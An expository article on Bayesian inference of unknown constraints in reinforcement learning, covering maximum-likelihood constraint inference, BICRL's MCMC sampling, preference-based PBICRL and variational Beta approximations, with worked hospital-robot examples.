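# Bayesian inference of unknown constraints in reinforcement learning, and how to act on the posterior

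## Unknown constraints, and why a single estimate can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected total reward. People can often write down a serviceable reward in a line or two, such as one for reaching the destination quickly and using little energy. The limits on how the agent may go about the task are harder to write down, because people follow most of them without stating them. Subramanian, Liu and colleagues observe in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such constraints are too numerous and complex to specify completely.

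An agent can instead infer the constraints by watching people who obey them. Its observations are nearly always incomplete, and several different constraints usually fit them. Early methods nevertheless returned a single constraint. Bayesian methods give every candidate a probability, and the agent plans with the whole distribution.

### Hard and soft constraints

The standard model of a task with limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget ε. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

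$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \varepsilon .$$

Here T is the last time step, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. The expectation averages over any randomness in the environment and the policy.

The size of the budget determines whether the constraint is hard or soft. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call the constraint hard when the budget is zero. Since costs are never negative, the agent can never take a step that has a cost. A budget above zero gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a soft constraint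 permits even very costly states if the chance of reaching them is small enough. For example, with a budget of 1 and no discounting, an agent may run a 1% risk of an event that costs 100.

Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objects to replacing a constraint with a penalty in the reward, because a reward can discourage a behaviour but cannot rule it out. Liu and colleagues give an example where this matters. A short route through some state earns a reward of 10, a longer route around it earns 9, and the expert always takes the longer one. A learner can explain this by inferring that the state is forbidden, or that it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the short route's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the longer route earns only 8, the agent with the constraint still goes around, but the agent with the penalty takes the short route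 because 8.5 is more than 8.

### What a detour reveals

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is the problem of recovering an unknown cost function from demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions) of an expert who obeys the constraint. Most methods take the rest of the task as given, including the nominal reward (the reward without the unknown constraint), and infer only the constraint. This is a strong assumption, but Liu and colleagues explain that without a fixed reward, many combinations of reward and constraint would account for the same behaviour.

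When the reward is known, an expert's choice to give up reward is evidence of a constraint. Anwar and colleagues draw a cartoon of an expert who crosses a river by the farther of two bridges because a lion stands on the nearer one. An observer who doesn't know about the lion can still infer that something is wrong with the nearer bridge. The method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) applies this reasoning by generating higher-reward trajectories that the expert could have taken and treating all of them as unsafe.

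*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) proves that if the expert is perfect, any alternative to a stretch of its path that starts from the same point and would earn more, counting the best permitted continuation afterwards, must break the constraint in at least one step. If every step were permitted, a perfect expert would have followed the alternative and carried on from its end, because doing so would have given a higher total.

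An expert's detour shows only that at least one cell on the better path is forbidden, not which ones. If that path crosses five cells that no expert has ever entered, 2⁵ − 1 = 31 different sets of forbidden cells would explain the detour equally well. In continuous spaces the number of candidates is often infinite, as Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*.

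Other constraints leave no trace. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single path and three sets of barriers that fit it. A barrier in the middle of the grid explains the path's detour. Barriers along the top and bottom edges would hardly have changed the route, so we cannot tell from the path whether they exist.

### A model of an imperfect expert

Real people make mistakes and have habits, and one odd trip should not prove that a road is closed. Most ICRL methods therefore assume a maximum-entropy expert, a model that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Such an expert takes equally good paths equally often and prefers better paths exponentially more. Write C for a constraint hypothesis (one candidate answer to the question of what is off limits, with its own cost function), ξ for a trajectory and R(ξ) for its total nominal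 reward. With a hard constraint, the probability of a trajectory that obeys C is

$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi'\ \text{obeys}\ C} e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

and a trajectory that breaks C has probability zero. The number β measures the expert's skill: at β = 0 the expert picks permitted paths at random, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. The sum Z(C), the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is exact only where actions have certain outcomes.

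The model is crude, but it has some empirical support. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on held-out trips. Its most likely route covered about 79% of the distance the drivers drove, compared with 72% for a predictor that assumed they took the fastest route.

A small example shows the formula at work. A hospital has one restricted area, which is either the laboratory, the ward or the atrium, and nobody has told the delivery robot which. The porters know. On a certain trip a porter can choose among three routes, and with β = 1 the model gives these probabilities:

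| Porter's route | Areas crossed | Nominal reward | Probability if laboratory is off limits | Probability if ward is off limits | Probability if atrium is off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | laboratory, ward | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 |
| Garden path | none | 9 | 1 | 0.924 | 0.263 |
| Back corridor | laboratory | 6.5 | 0 | 0.076 | 0.022 |

The robot watches two trips, and both times the porter takes the garden path. If the trips are independent, the probability of seeing this (the likelihood) is 1 under the laboratory hypothesis, 0.924² = 0.854 under the ward hypothesis and 0.263² = 0.069 under the atrium hypothesis. The atrium hypothesis has the lowest likelihood because the atrium lies on none of these routes, so it gives the porter no reason to avoid the main corridor.

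### Maximum likelihood, and the single answer it returns

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turned this model into a method for finding constraints, and much of the later work starts from it. The method assumes that all hypotheses are equally probable before the data come in, so the most probable hypothesis afterwards is the one with the highest likelihood.

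For N demonstrations that all obey C, the likelihood is the product of their exponentiated rewards divided by Z(C) to the power N. The product is the same for every such C, so the likelihoods differ only through Z(C). Ruling out high-reward paths lowers Z(C) and so raises the likelihood, as long as the expert took none of those paths.

Taken literally, this rule leads to the absurd result of forbidding every action the expert never took, because that gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only elementary constraints (one state, one action or one feature of the environment) and adding them one at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability from paths the expert did not take. They stop when the next addition would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. This greedy search may not find the best combination, but they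 prove that two rounds remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair of constraints would remove. For any number of rounds, the search removes at least about 63% of what the best set of the same size would.

In their experiments, the method both missed real constraints and inferred false ones. In a 9-by-9 grid world, it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would almost never move that way even if allowed. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it reproduced the observed behaviour closely, but many of the constraints it added were false. When 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor, the method found the obstacle, though not every cell of it, and also marked three unrelated cells.

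This approach is still in use and still produces errors. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extended the greedy search to experts with different preferences. From 20 trajectories on a 6-by-6 grid, the algorithm correctly marked the water tiles as off limits, but it also marked several harmless tiles that no expert had happened to visit. False constraints like these make an agent needlessly cautious, while a missed constraint can make it dangerous. A list of constraints alone doesn't show which entries or omissions are doubtful.

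In the hospital, the greedy search starts with the trips that a porter with no restrictions would make. Closing the laboratory would remove 73.7% of those trips and closing the ward would remove 71.5%, so the search adds the laboratory as a constraint. Closing the ward as well would remove no more trips, so the search stops and outputs only that the laboratory is off limits.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Both hypotheses explain equally well why the porter avoided the main corridor. The laboratory is favoured only because, if the laboratory were open, the porter would enter the slow back corridor by mistake on about 8% of trips, and it did not do so on either of the two trips observed. At that rate, it would take 38 identical trips along the garden path before the evidence favoured the laboratory over the ward by 20 to 1.

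The robot now has to make a delivery of its own, between two other points, with four routes to choose from:

| Robot's route | Nominal reward | Breaks the rule if the restricted area is |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 10 | the ward |
| Through the laboratory | 9 | the laboratory |
| Through the atrium | 8 | the atrium |
| Around the building | 5 | none of the three |

The two leading hypotheses are that the laboratory is off limits and that the ward is off limits. The best permitted route goes through the ward under the first hypothesis and through the laboratory under the second, so each route enters the area that the other hypothesis forbids. A robot that has only the single best estimate, that the laboratory is off limits, drives through the ward, and its model of the task doesn't include the possibility that the ward is off limits.

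### Keeping a probability for every hypothesis

The Bayesian alternative starts from a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$P(C\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'}P(D\mid C')\,P(C')} .$$

The result is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data D. In the hospital, with a prior of one third for each area, the posterior is 0.52 for the laboratory, 0.44 for the ward and 0.04 for the atrium. Driving through the ward therefore has a 44% chance of breaking the rule. The atrium route earns only 2 points less reward and cuts that chance to 4%. A planner that uses only the most probable hypothesis, the laboratory, would not choose the atrium route, because it treats the ward as perfectly safe.

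The prior matters most when the data are weak. If the hospital's planners had started with probabilities of 0.36 for the ward, 0.30 for the laboratory and 0.34 for the atrium, the same two trips would have made the ward the most probable restricted area. A robot that kept only the most probable area would then have driven through the laboratory instead. The two posteriors differ much less than the routes, because both give the laboratory and the ward similar probabilities and the atrium a much lower one.

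The posterior also depends on the model of the expert. Chou and colleagues use a stricter model, in which a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that would make it locally optimal and impossible under all others. Applying Bayes' rule then eliminates the constraints inconsistent with the demonstration and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the porter were perfectly optimal, this would rule out the atrium and leave the laboratory and the ward equally probable.

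A posterior also yields a credible set, a set of hypotheses whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. At the 95% level, the hospital's credible set contains the laboratory and the ward, which together have probability 0.96. The remaining uncertainty between them is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data. The ward is either always off limits or never, so its 44% probability is not the share of days it closes, and asking a porter could settle which is true. Asking porters would not remove randomness in the environment, such as a lift that sometimes sticks.

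Ramachandran and Amir derived a posterior distribution over reward functions in 2007. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) did the same for constraints in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, aiming to use the posterior to plan robust policies and to choose what to learn next. Computing a posterior over three hypotheses takes only a few lines of arithmetic. But in a 9-by-9 grid where any combination of cells might be off limits, there are 2⁸¹ hypotheses, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. No computer can list them all, so practical methods have to estimate the posterior from a sample.

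## Computing the posterior by sampling

Planning usually requires only specific probabilities, such as the probability that a certain corridor is off limits, rather than the probability of every hypothesis. A random sample from the posterior gives good enough estimates of these. If 105 out of 1,000 sampled hypotheses forbid the corridor, the probability is about 0.105. Drawing such a sample is difficult because, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, the posterior over constraints has no closed form, and the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all the hypotheses.

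Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) algorithms avoid computing the sum in the denominator. An MCMC algorithm holds one hypothesis at a time, proposes a small change to it, and accepts or rejects the change based on the ratio of the new and old versions' posterior probabilities. The denominator cancels in this ratio. If the chain of hypotheses runs for long enough, the share of steps it spends at each one approaches that hypothesis's posterior probability. *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 workshop paper by Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar, applied MCMC to constraints, and their 2022 journal paper developed the work further. The method is called Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (BICRL).

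### An expert who sometimes breaks the rule

BICRL represents a constraint hypothesis as a list of zeros and ones with one entry per state, where 1 marks a forbidden state. It adds a penalty λ, the reward the expert loses on entering a forbidden state. This penalty is part of the model of the expert, so a robot that has inferred which states are forbidden can still treat them as strictly off limits in its own planning.

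A finite penalty makes violations unlikely but not impossible, which helps with real demonstrations because experts sometimes make mistakes. The method of Scobee and Sastry cannot learn a constraint that the expert violates even once.

A smaller example than the hospital shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose an expert can take one of three routes: A, with a reward of 10, B, with a reward of 8, or C, with a reward of 5. C is certainly allowed. A and B are each forbidden independently with a prior probability of 0.2. Taking a forbidden route reduces the expert's reward by 6, and β is 0.5. The robot sees the expert take A once and B once.

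If nothing is forbidden, the three routes have weights e^(0.5×10) = 148.4, e^(0.5×8) = 54.6 and e^(0.5×5) = 12.2, which add up to 215.2. The expert then takes A with probability 148.4/215.2 = 0.690 and B with probability 54.6/215.2 = 0.254. If only A is forbidden, A is worth 10 − 6 = 4 to the expert and its weight drops to e² = 7.4. The total is now 74.2, so the probability of a trip on A falls to 0.100 and that of a trip on B rises to 0.736. The same arithmetic for the other two hypotheses completes the table:

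| Forbidden | Prior | Probability of a trip on A | Probability of a trip on B | Prior × both trips | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.64 | 0.6897 | 0.2537 | 0.11199 | 0.877 |
| only A | 0.16 | 0.0996 | 0.7361 | 0.01173 | 0.092 |
| only B | 0.16 | 0.9088 | 0.0166 | 0.00242 | 0.019 |
| A and B | 0.04 | 0.3315 | 0.1220 | 0.00162 | 0.013 |

The products of prior and likelihood add up to 0.12776, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior. A is therefore forbidden with probability 0.092 + 0.013 = 0.105, and B with probability 0.019 + 0.013 = 0.032.

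The expert used each route once, but the two trips are stronger evidence that B is allowed than that A is. The expert gave up 2 points by taking B, which a ban on A would explain. Neither trip gives a similar reason to suspect a ban on B. If the bans were strict, the two trips would have proved that both routes are allowed.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed penalty. If the penalty for a violation were only 2, the same two trips would raise the probability of a ban on A from 0.2 to 0.23, because an expert would often accept such a small penalty. BICRL therefore treats the penalty as unknown and samples it together with the list of forbidden states.

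The posterior also depends on the prior. According to Liu and colleagues, BICRL starts from an uninformative prior. If that means even odds of a ban on each route in the example (with the penalty back at 6), the posterior probabilities of a ban are 0.37 for A and 0.18 for B, several times the figures in the table.

### One step of the sampler

Each step of the chain starts from a current hypothesis and does four things:

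1. It proposes a change, either flipping one entry in the list of forbidden states or moving the penalty up or down by a random amount.
2. It plans the task again, to find out how the expert would act if the changed hypothesis were true.
3. It computes the likelihood of the demonstrations from that plan.
4. It accepts the change or keeps the current hypothesis.

The planning step takes most of the work. In the three-route example the expert makes a single choice, but in a real task every action affects what the expert can do later. BICRL handles this with soft value functions, which score a state by the reward a noisy expert can expect from there on. Write C(s′) = 1 if the next state s′ is forbidden and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the equations are

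$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')-\lambda C(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a}e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

and the expert takes action a in state s with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}.$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing from the next state, and V(s) is a softened maximum of Q(s, a) over the available actions. As β grows, V(s) approaches the value of the best action. The algorithm computes both functions backwards from the last time step.

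In the three-route example, V is 2 × log 215.2 = 10.74 if nothing is forbidden. The probability of a trip on A is then e^(0.5×(10 − 10.74)) = 0.69, as before. Banning A lowers V to 8.61.

Liu and colleagues write the penalty term as λ times the logarithm of a zero-or-one indicator. Taken literally, this makes any violation impossible, whatever the value of λ. Only a finite penalty, as in the equations above, allows for an expert who occasionally breaks the rule. Papadimitriou and colleagues list learning from suboptimal demonstrations as one of the method's main advantages.

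The likelihood is the product of π(a | s) over all the recorded actions, multiplied by the probability that the environment responded as it did. This probability is the same under every hypothesis, so it cancels when hypotheses are compared. The model also remains exact when outcomes are random, because it gives a probability for each action separately, and the expert chooses each action by its average result before knowing the outcome.

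To decide whether to accept, the algorithm multiplies likelihood by prior for both hypotheses and divides the new product by the old one. If the ratio is at least 1, it accepts. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the ratio. (This simple rule is correct when a proposal and its reverse are equally likely, which holds for flips and for symmetric changes to the penalty.)

Suppose the chain for the three routes is at "nothing forbidden" and the proposal is to forbid A. The ratio is 0.01173/0.11199, so the chain accepts about one such proposal in ten. It accepts a proposal to forbid B about once in 46 times. From "only A forbidden", it always accepts a proposal to lift the ban. If each step picks A or B at random, the chain stays at "nothing forbidden" for about 16 steps at a time, then moves briefly to the other three hypotheses. In the long run it spends 12.3% of its steps on those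 three, exactly their share of the posterior.

Liu and colleagues describe BICRL as working in successive runs, with the posterior from one run serving as the prior for the next. This is correct if each run uses new demonstrations, but reusing old ones counts the same evidence more than once. In the example, using the same two trips twice would lower the probability of a ban on A from 0.105 to 0.045.

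### The most probable hypothesis and the average

BICRL summarizes the samples in two ways. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the most probable combination of forbidden states and penalty. The posterior mean averages all the samples, so its entry for each state is the probability that the state is forbidden.

For the three routes, the MAP estimate is that nothing is forbidden, which omits the 12.3% chance that something is. The posterior mean, (0.105, 0.032), is more informative, but it isn't a possible set of rules because a route is either forbidden or not.

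The mean also omits the correlation between the bans. If the two bans were independent, the probability that both are in force would be 0.105 × 0.032 = 0.0034. The posterior gives 0.013, nearly four times as much. A planner whose decisions depend on combinations of bans, for instance when choosing a fallback route in case A is closed, has to use the samples themselves.

An entry in the posterior mean can also reflect the prior alone. If a state is so far from every sensible route that banning it would hardly change the expert's behaviour, the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about whether it is banned, and its probability stays near the prior. With a prior of 0.5, such a state ends up at about 0.5, which could be mistaken for evidence of a ban.

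### Partial demonstrations and divided maps

The maximum-entropy formula for a whole trajectory compares one complete path with all others, so it requires the path's start and end points. BICRL's likelihood is a product of terms, each involving one state and one action. According to Papadimitriou and colleagues, the method can therefore learn from partial trajectories, and even from unconnected state–action pairs.

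Suppose a camera at a junction records a porter turning left and then loses sight of them. Given the porter's goal, the robot can use this observation without the rest of the trip, because the soft values at the junction account for everything the porter could have done afterwards. If the task has a deadline, the robot also needs the time the porter had left.

The hierarchical version of BICRL, also by Papadimitriou and colleagues, divides the environment into regions, infers the constraints in each region separately, and combines the results into an estimate for the whole environment. This is possible because BICRL can learn from partial trajectories, which are all that each region contains.

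Dividing a 9-by-9 grid into nine 3-by-3 blocks reduces the number of hypotheses from 2⁸¹ to 4,608, with 2⁹ = 512 for each block. But the division can also lose information, at least in principle. If an expert avoids a path that crosses two blocks, the right conclusion may be that one of the blocks contains a forbidden cell, without any way to tell which. Two separate posteriors cannot represent this, since each covers only its own cells.

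Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and so leads to safer policies. They describe the hierarchical version as accurate and computationally efficient. Researchers have tested the method mainly in small environments with discrete state spaces, and Liu and colleagues consider extending it to continuous ones an open problem.

### The cost of planning for every proposal

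Planning on a small grid takes little compute. A 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves has 648 state–action pairs, so a 20-step plan takes about 13,000 small updates, and a computer can easily score thousands of hypotheses this way. A robot arm or a walking machine has no such table of states, and working out how an expert would behave under a single hypothesis may take a full training run.

The number of hypotheses adds to the computation, because it doubles with every additional state. A chain of a million steps on the 9-by-9 grid visits at most one hypothesis in 2.4 × 10¹⁸. That can be enough, since almost all of the others have negligible probability, but the chain has to find the probable ones by changing one cell at a time. If it picks cells at random, it needs about 400 proposals on average to try every cell at least once.

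Many researchers avoid the full set of combinations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes searching them as intractable and instead uses a learned function that estimates the probability that each action is safe. Shah and colleagues compute a posterior only over which type of expert produced each trajectory, and their greedy search for constraints considers only the states that no expert visited. In the three-route example, that search would stop considering both A and B after two trips.

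Another way to save effort is to plan in advance. Park, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a precursor of BICRL. Their method splits a single demonstration into subtasks without fixing the number of subtasks beforehand. Each subtask has its own goal and constraints, such as keeping a tool aligned with a pipe. The method uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. Here it alternates between redrawing the assignment of observations to subtasks and redrawing the subtasks' goals and constraints.

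To keep this manageable, Park and colleagues severely restrict the hypotheses. Goals must be states that appear in the demonstration. Each subtask has either every elementary constraint consistent with its part of the demonstration or no constraints. Before sampling starts, they compute action values for a grid of possible constraints. During sampling, they look up the nearest entry for each sample.

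They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to pass a clamp along a pipe. They trained it on one demonstration on a straight pipe and tested it from 100 random starting positions on each of four pipes. The method succeeded every time on the straight pipe and on one with a 90-degree bend. It succeeded at least 97 times on a 180-degree bend and at least 95 times on a pipe with several bends. A maximum-entropy method that learned only a reward succeeded 39 times on the 180-degree bend and never on the pipe with several bends. The experiment is good evidence that constraints carry over to new environments. It provides less evidence about uncertainty, because the robot acted only on the most frequent sample.

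Inferring rewards rather than constraints involves the same planning computation, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids by sampling the values of actions and converting them to rewards afterwards. Computing values from a reward requires planning, but computing a reward from values takes little more than a subtraction, so each step takes much less computation than in earlier MCMC methods. The method doesn't transfer directly to BICRL, where the nominal reward is fixed and each state either carries the penalty or does not. Nearly all sets of values would therefore correspond to no constraint hypothesis.

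### Comparing recorded trajectories

BICRL has to plan because the likelihood of a demonstration depends on everything else the expert could have done. When a person says that one recorded trajectory is better than another, the likelihood of that judgment depends only on the two trajectories, so computing it requires no planning. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) used such judgments to extend Bayesian reward inference to tasks with visual input. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, used them to infer constraints. Their method is called preference-based BICRL (PBICRL).

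A hypothesis in PBICRL states which features of the environment carry a penalty, and how large each penalty is. A feature might be presence in a certain zone. BICRL has one penalty for all forbidden states, whereas here hitting a pedestrian can count for more than brushing against a branch. Let R̄ᵢ be the average reward per step of trajectory i, penalties included. The probability that a person prefers i to j is

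$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar R_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar R_j}} .$$

With m = 0, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options. The sum in the denominator has two terms, no matter how many trajectories are possible. The computer can add up the features of each recorded trajectory once. After that, scoring a new hypothesis takes only simple arithmetic.

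Suppose a supervisor in the three-route example says that a trip on C is better than a trip on A. With m = 0, the model gives this judgment a probability of 0.076 if A is allowed, because a trip on A is then worth 10 and a trip on C is worth 5. If A is forbidden, a trip on A is worth only 4, and the probability of the judgment is 0.622. The judgment multiplies the odds of a ban on A by 8.2, so the probability of a ban would rise from 0.105 to 0.49.

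The number m is a margin. An ordinary ranking records that one trajectory is worse than another, but not whether it is slightly worse or disastrous. Subtracting m from the preferred trajectory's score means the reward difference must be larger for the same preference to be equally probable. With β = 1 and a reward difference of 2, for example, the preference has a probability of 0.88 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 2. With that margin, the difference must be 4 for the probability to return to 0.88.

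People find it tedious to compare every pair of trajectories, so Papadimitriou and Brown ask them only to sort the trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The method derives the comparisons from the groups, so three groups of 60 trajectories each give 3 × 60 × 60 = 10,800 comparisons from 180 decisions. The likelihood treats each comparison as separate evidence, so the posterior is probably narrower than it should be.

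In a simulated navigation task with two forbidden zones, the true penalties were 10 and 100. An older preference method, which has no on–off indicators for constraints, wrongly assigned penalties to features that had none. PBICRL identified the two real constraints. After the expert stated that the gap between bad and very bad trajectories was about four times the gap between good and bad, the margins improved PBICRL's estimate of the penalties. Tuning the margins requires running the inference again for every set considered.

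Papadimitriou and Brown also compared PBICRL with Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL), a method that alternates between training a policy and updating the constraint. The two test environments were HalfCheetah and Ant, simulated running robots that lose reward beyond an invisible line. The line was at position 8 for HalfCheetah and at position 10 for Ant, and the methods had to find it. The results are averages over five runs:

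| | ICL | PBICRL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, HalfCheetah | 69.74 | 0.073 |
| Mean squared error, Ant | 103.37 | 0.20 |
| Running time in seconds, HalfCheetah | 20,650 | 3,298 |
| Running time in seconds, Ant | 22,703 | 3,165 |

An error of 69.74 means ICL typically missed the line by more than 8 units, and it tended to place it near the robot's starting point. PBICRL was off by about 0.3 units for HalfCheetah and 0.4 for Ant. Papadimitriou and Brown describe their method as an order of magnitude faster, though by these figures it was six to seven times faster.

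The comparison is not quite even, because PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad trajectories with labels, while ICL received 200 that were all treated as good, although some violated the constraints. Bad trajectories are harmless to generate in a simulator, but in a hospital or on a road, someone has to violate a constraint first, or at least construct a convincing example of a violation.

PBICRL also needs a fair number of trajectories. With only 20 per group, its mean squared error for HalfCheetah was 50.68, with a standard deviation of 98.68, as would happen if four of the five runs had gone well and one had failed badly. The error fell to 0.13 with 50 per group and to 0.017 with 200. In Ant, 20 per group already gave an error of 0.78.

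The user could have seen from a posterior that one run had gone wrong, if its chain had explored properly. But PBICRL returns only the MAP estimate of the constraints and their penalties, and discards nearly all of the posterior sample it computes. Papadimitriou and Brown leave to future work the use of the full distribution for safer policies and for choosing new data.

### Slow mixing

The sample can be poor even if each proposal takes little compute. Successive hypotheses in a chain differ by at most one small change, so 1,000 steps carry less information than 1,000 independent draws. Those independent draws would estimate a probability of 0.105 to within about 0.02. The error can be far larger if the chain mixes slowly, meaning that it takes a long time to move between the plausible hypotheses.

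Constraints easily cause this problem, because a detour often has several explanations that are unlikely to be true together. Suppose that ten trips on a 9-by-9 grid all avoid a short path, and that a ban on either of two cells would fully explain this. Without a ban, the expert would make the detour on only 26% of trips. Each cell is forbidden with prior probability 0.01. By symmetry, the two explanations are equally probable.

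A chain that flips one cell at a time cannot go directly from one explanation to the other. It passes through either a hypothesis with neither ban, under which the ten detours are very improbable, or a hypothesis with both bans, which the prior makes 99 times less probable than one ban. The route through both bans is easier, but the chain proposes the right cell only once in 81 steps and accepts about one such proposal in 99. Half of the time it then goes back to where it started, so switching explanations takes about 16,000 steps on average.

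A run of 1,000 steps would therefore almost certainly stay with the first explanation it found. The estimated probability of being forbidden would be near one for one cell and near zero for the other, when it should be about one half for each. The robot would be as badly informed as if it had used a single estimate, but its probabilities would look trustworthy.

The usual precautions help only in part. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which samples rewards, runs each chain for 100 warm-up steps and then for 200 to 1,000 more, depending on the environment, and keeps every other sample. Discarding the warm-up removes the influence of the starting point only if the chain has had time to leave it. Its sampler, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, also uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves. A posterior over lists of zeros and ones has no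 slope, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can help with the size of a penalty but cannot by itself choose which states to forbid.

Running several chains from different starting points is a better check for the two-cell problem, since some chains would settle on one cell and some on the other. A proposal that lifts one ban and imposes another in the same step would remove the obstacle, because the two explanations are equally probable and the chain would always accept the exchange. But designing such a proposal requires guessing which bans can replace each other, and in a large environment that may be as hard as finding the constraints.

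## Approximate posteriors for large and continuous problems

For a walking robot or a car on a motorway, BICRL would need an infinitely long list of states, and planning for every proposal would take too much computation. Three families of methods therefore approximate the exact posterior with a more convenient distribution. The first places the uncertainty on each state and action separately, the second on a smooth function over space, and the third on the weights of a neural network. Each loses some of the uncertainty in the exact posterior.

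### A Beta distribution for each state and action

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL). VICRL gives every state–action pair a permissibility φ(s, a), a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed), and sets the cost to 1 − φ(s, a). A neural network takes the state and action as input and outputs two positive numbers, u and v, which define a Beta distribution over the permissibility with mean u/(u + v).

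A Beta distribution's two parameters carry more information than its mean. Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both have a mean of 0.8, but their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04. A planner that uses only the mean ignores this difference, and Subramanian and colleagues object that a mean constraint has no confidence level and is insensitive to the number of demonstrations. A Beta distribution can also express doubt about a strict ban by concentrating probability near both 0 and 1. Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts 41% of its probability within 0.1 of either 0 or 1, compared with 20% for the flat Beta(1, 1).

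### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference turns the search for a posterior into an optimisation. It takes a family of distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p), the average of log q − log p under q, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior directly, but Bayes' rule gives

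$$\log P(D)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(D\mid\phi)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,P(\phi)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,P(\phi\mid D)\big).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount. The first term of the bound rewards q for explaining the demonstrations, and the second penalises it for moving away from the prior.

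The hospital example is small enough that we can check this by hand. The likelihood of the porter's two trips was 1 under a ban on the laboratory, 0.854 under a ban on the ward and 0.069 under a ban on the atrium. Each ban had a prior probability of one third.

| Distribution q | Average log-likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is the laboratory | 0 | 1.099 | −1.099 |
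| The prior, unchanged | −0.943 | 0 | −0.943 |
| The exact posterior | −0.166 | 0.278 | −0.445 |

A distribution that is certain about the laboratory explains the trips best but scores worst, below the unchanged prior. This is because two trips are too little evidence to justify that much confidence.

For a single Beta distribution with prior Beta(u₀, v₀), the KL term in VICRL is

$$\log\frac{\Gamma(u+v)}{\Gamma(u_0+v_0)}+\log\frac{\Gamma(u_0)\,\Gamma(v_0)}{\Gamma(u)\,\Gamma(v)}+(u-u_0)\big[\psi(u)-\psi(u+v)\big]+(v-v_0)\big[\psi(v)-\psi(u+v)\big],$$

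where Γ is the gamma function and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. With a flat prior, Beta(2, 1) incurs a penalty of 0.19 and Beta(9, 1) a penalty of 1.31, so the data have to support the more confident distribution much more strongly.

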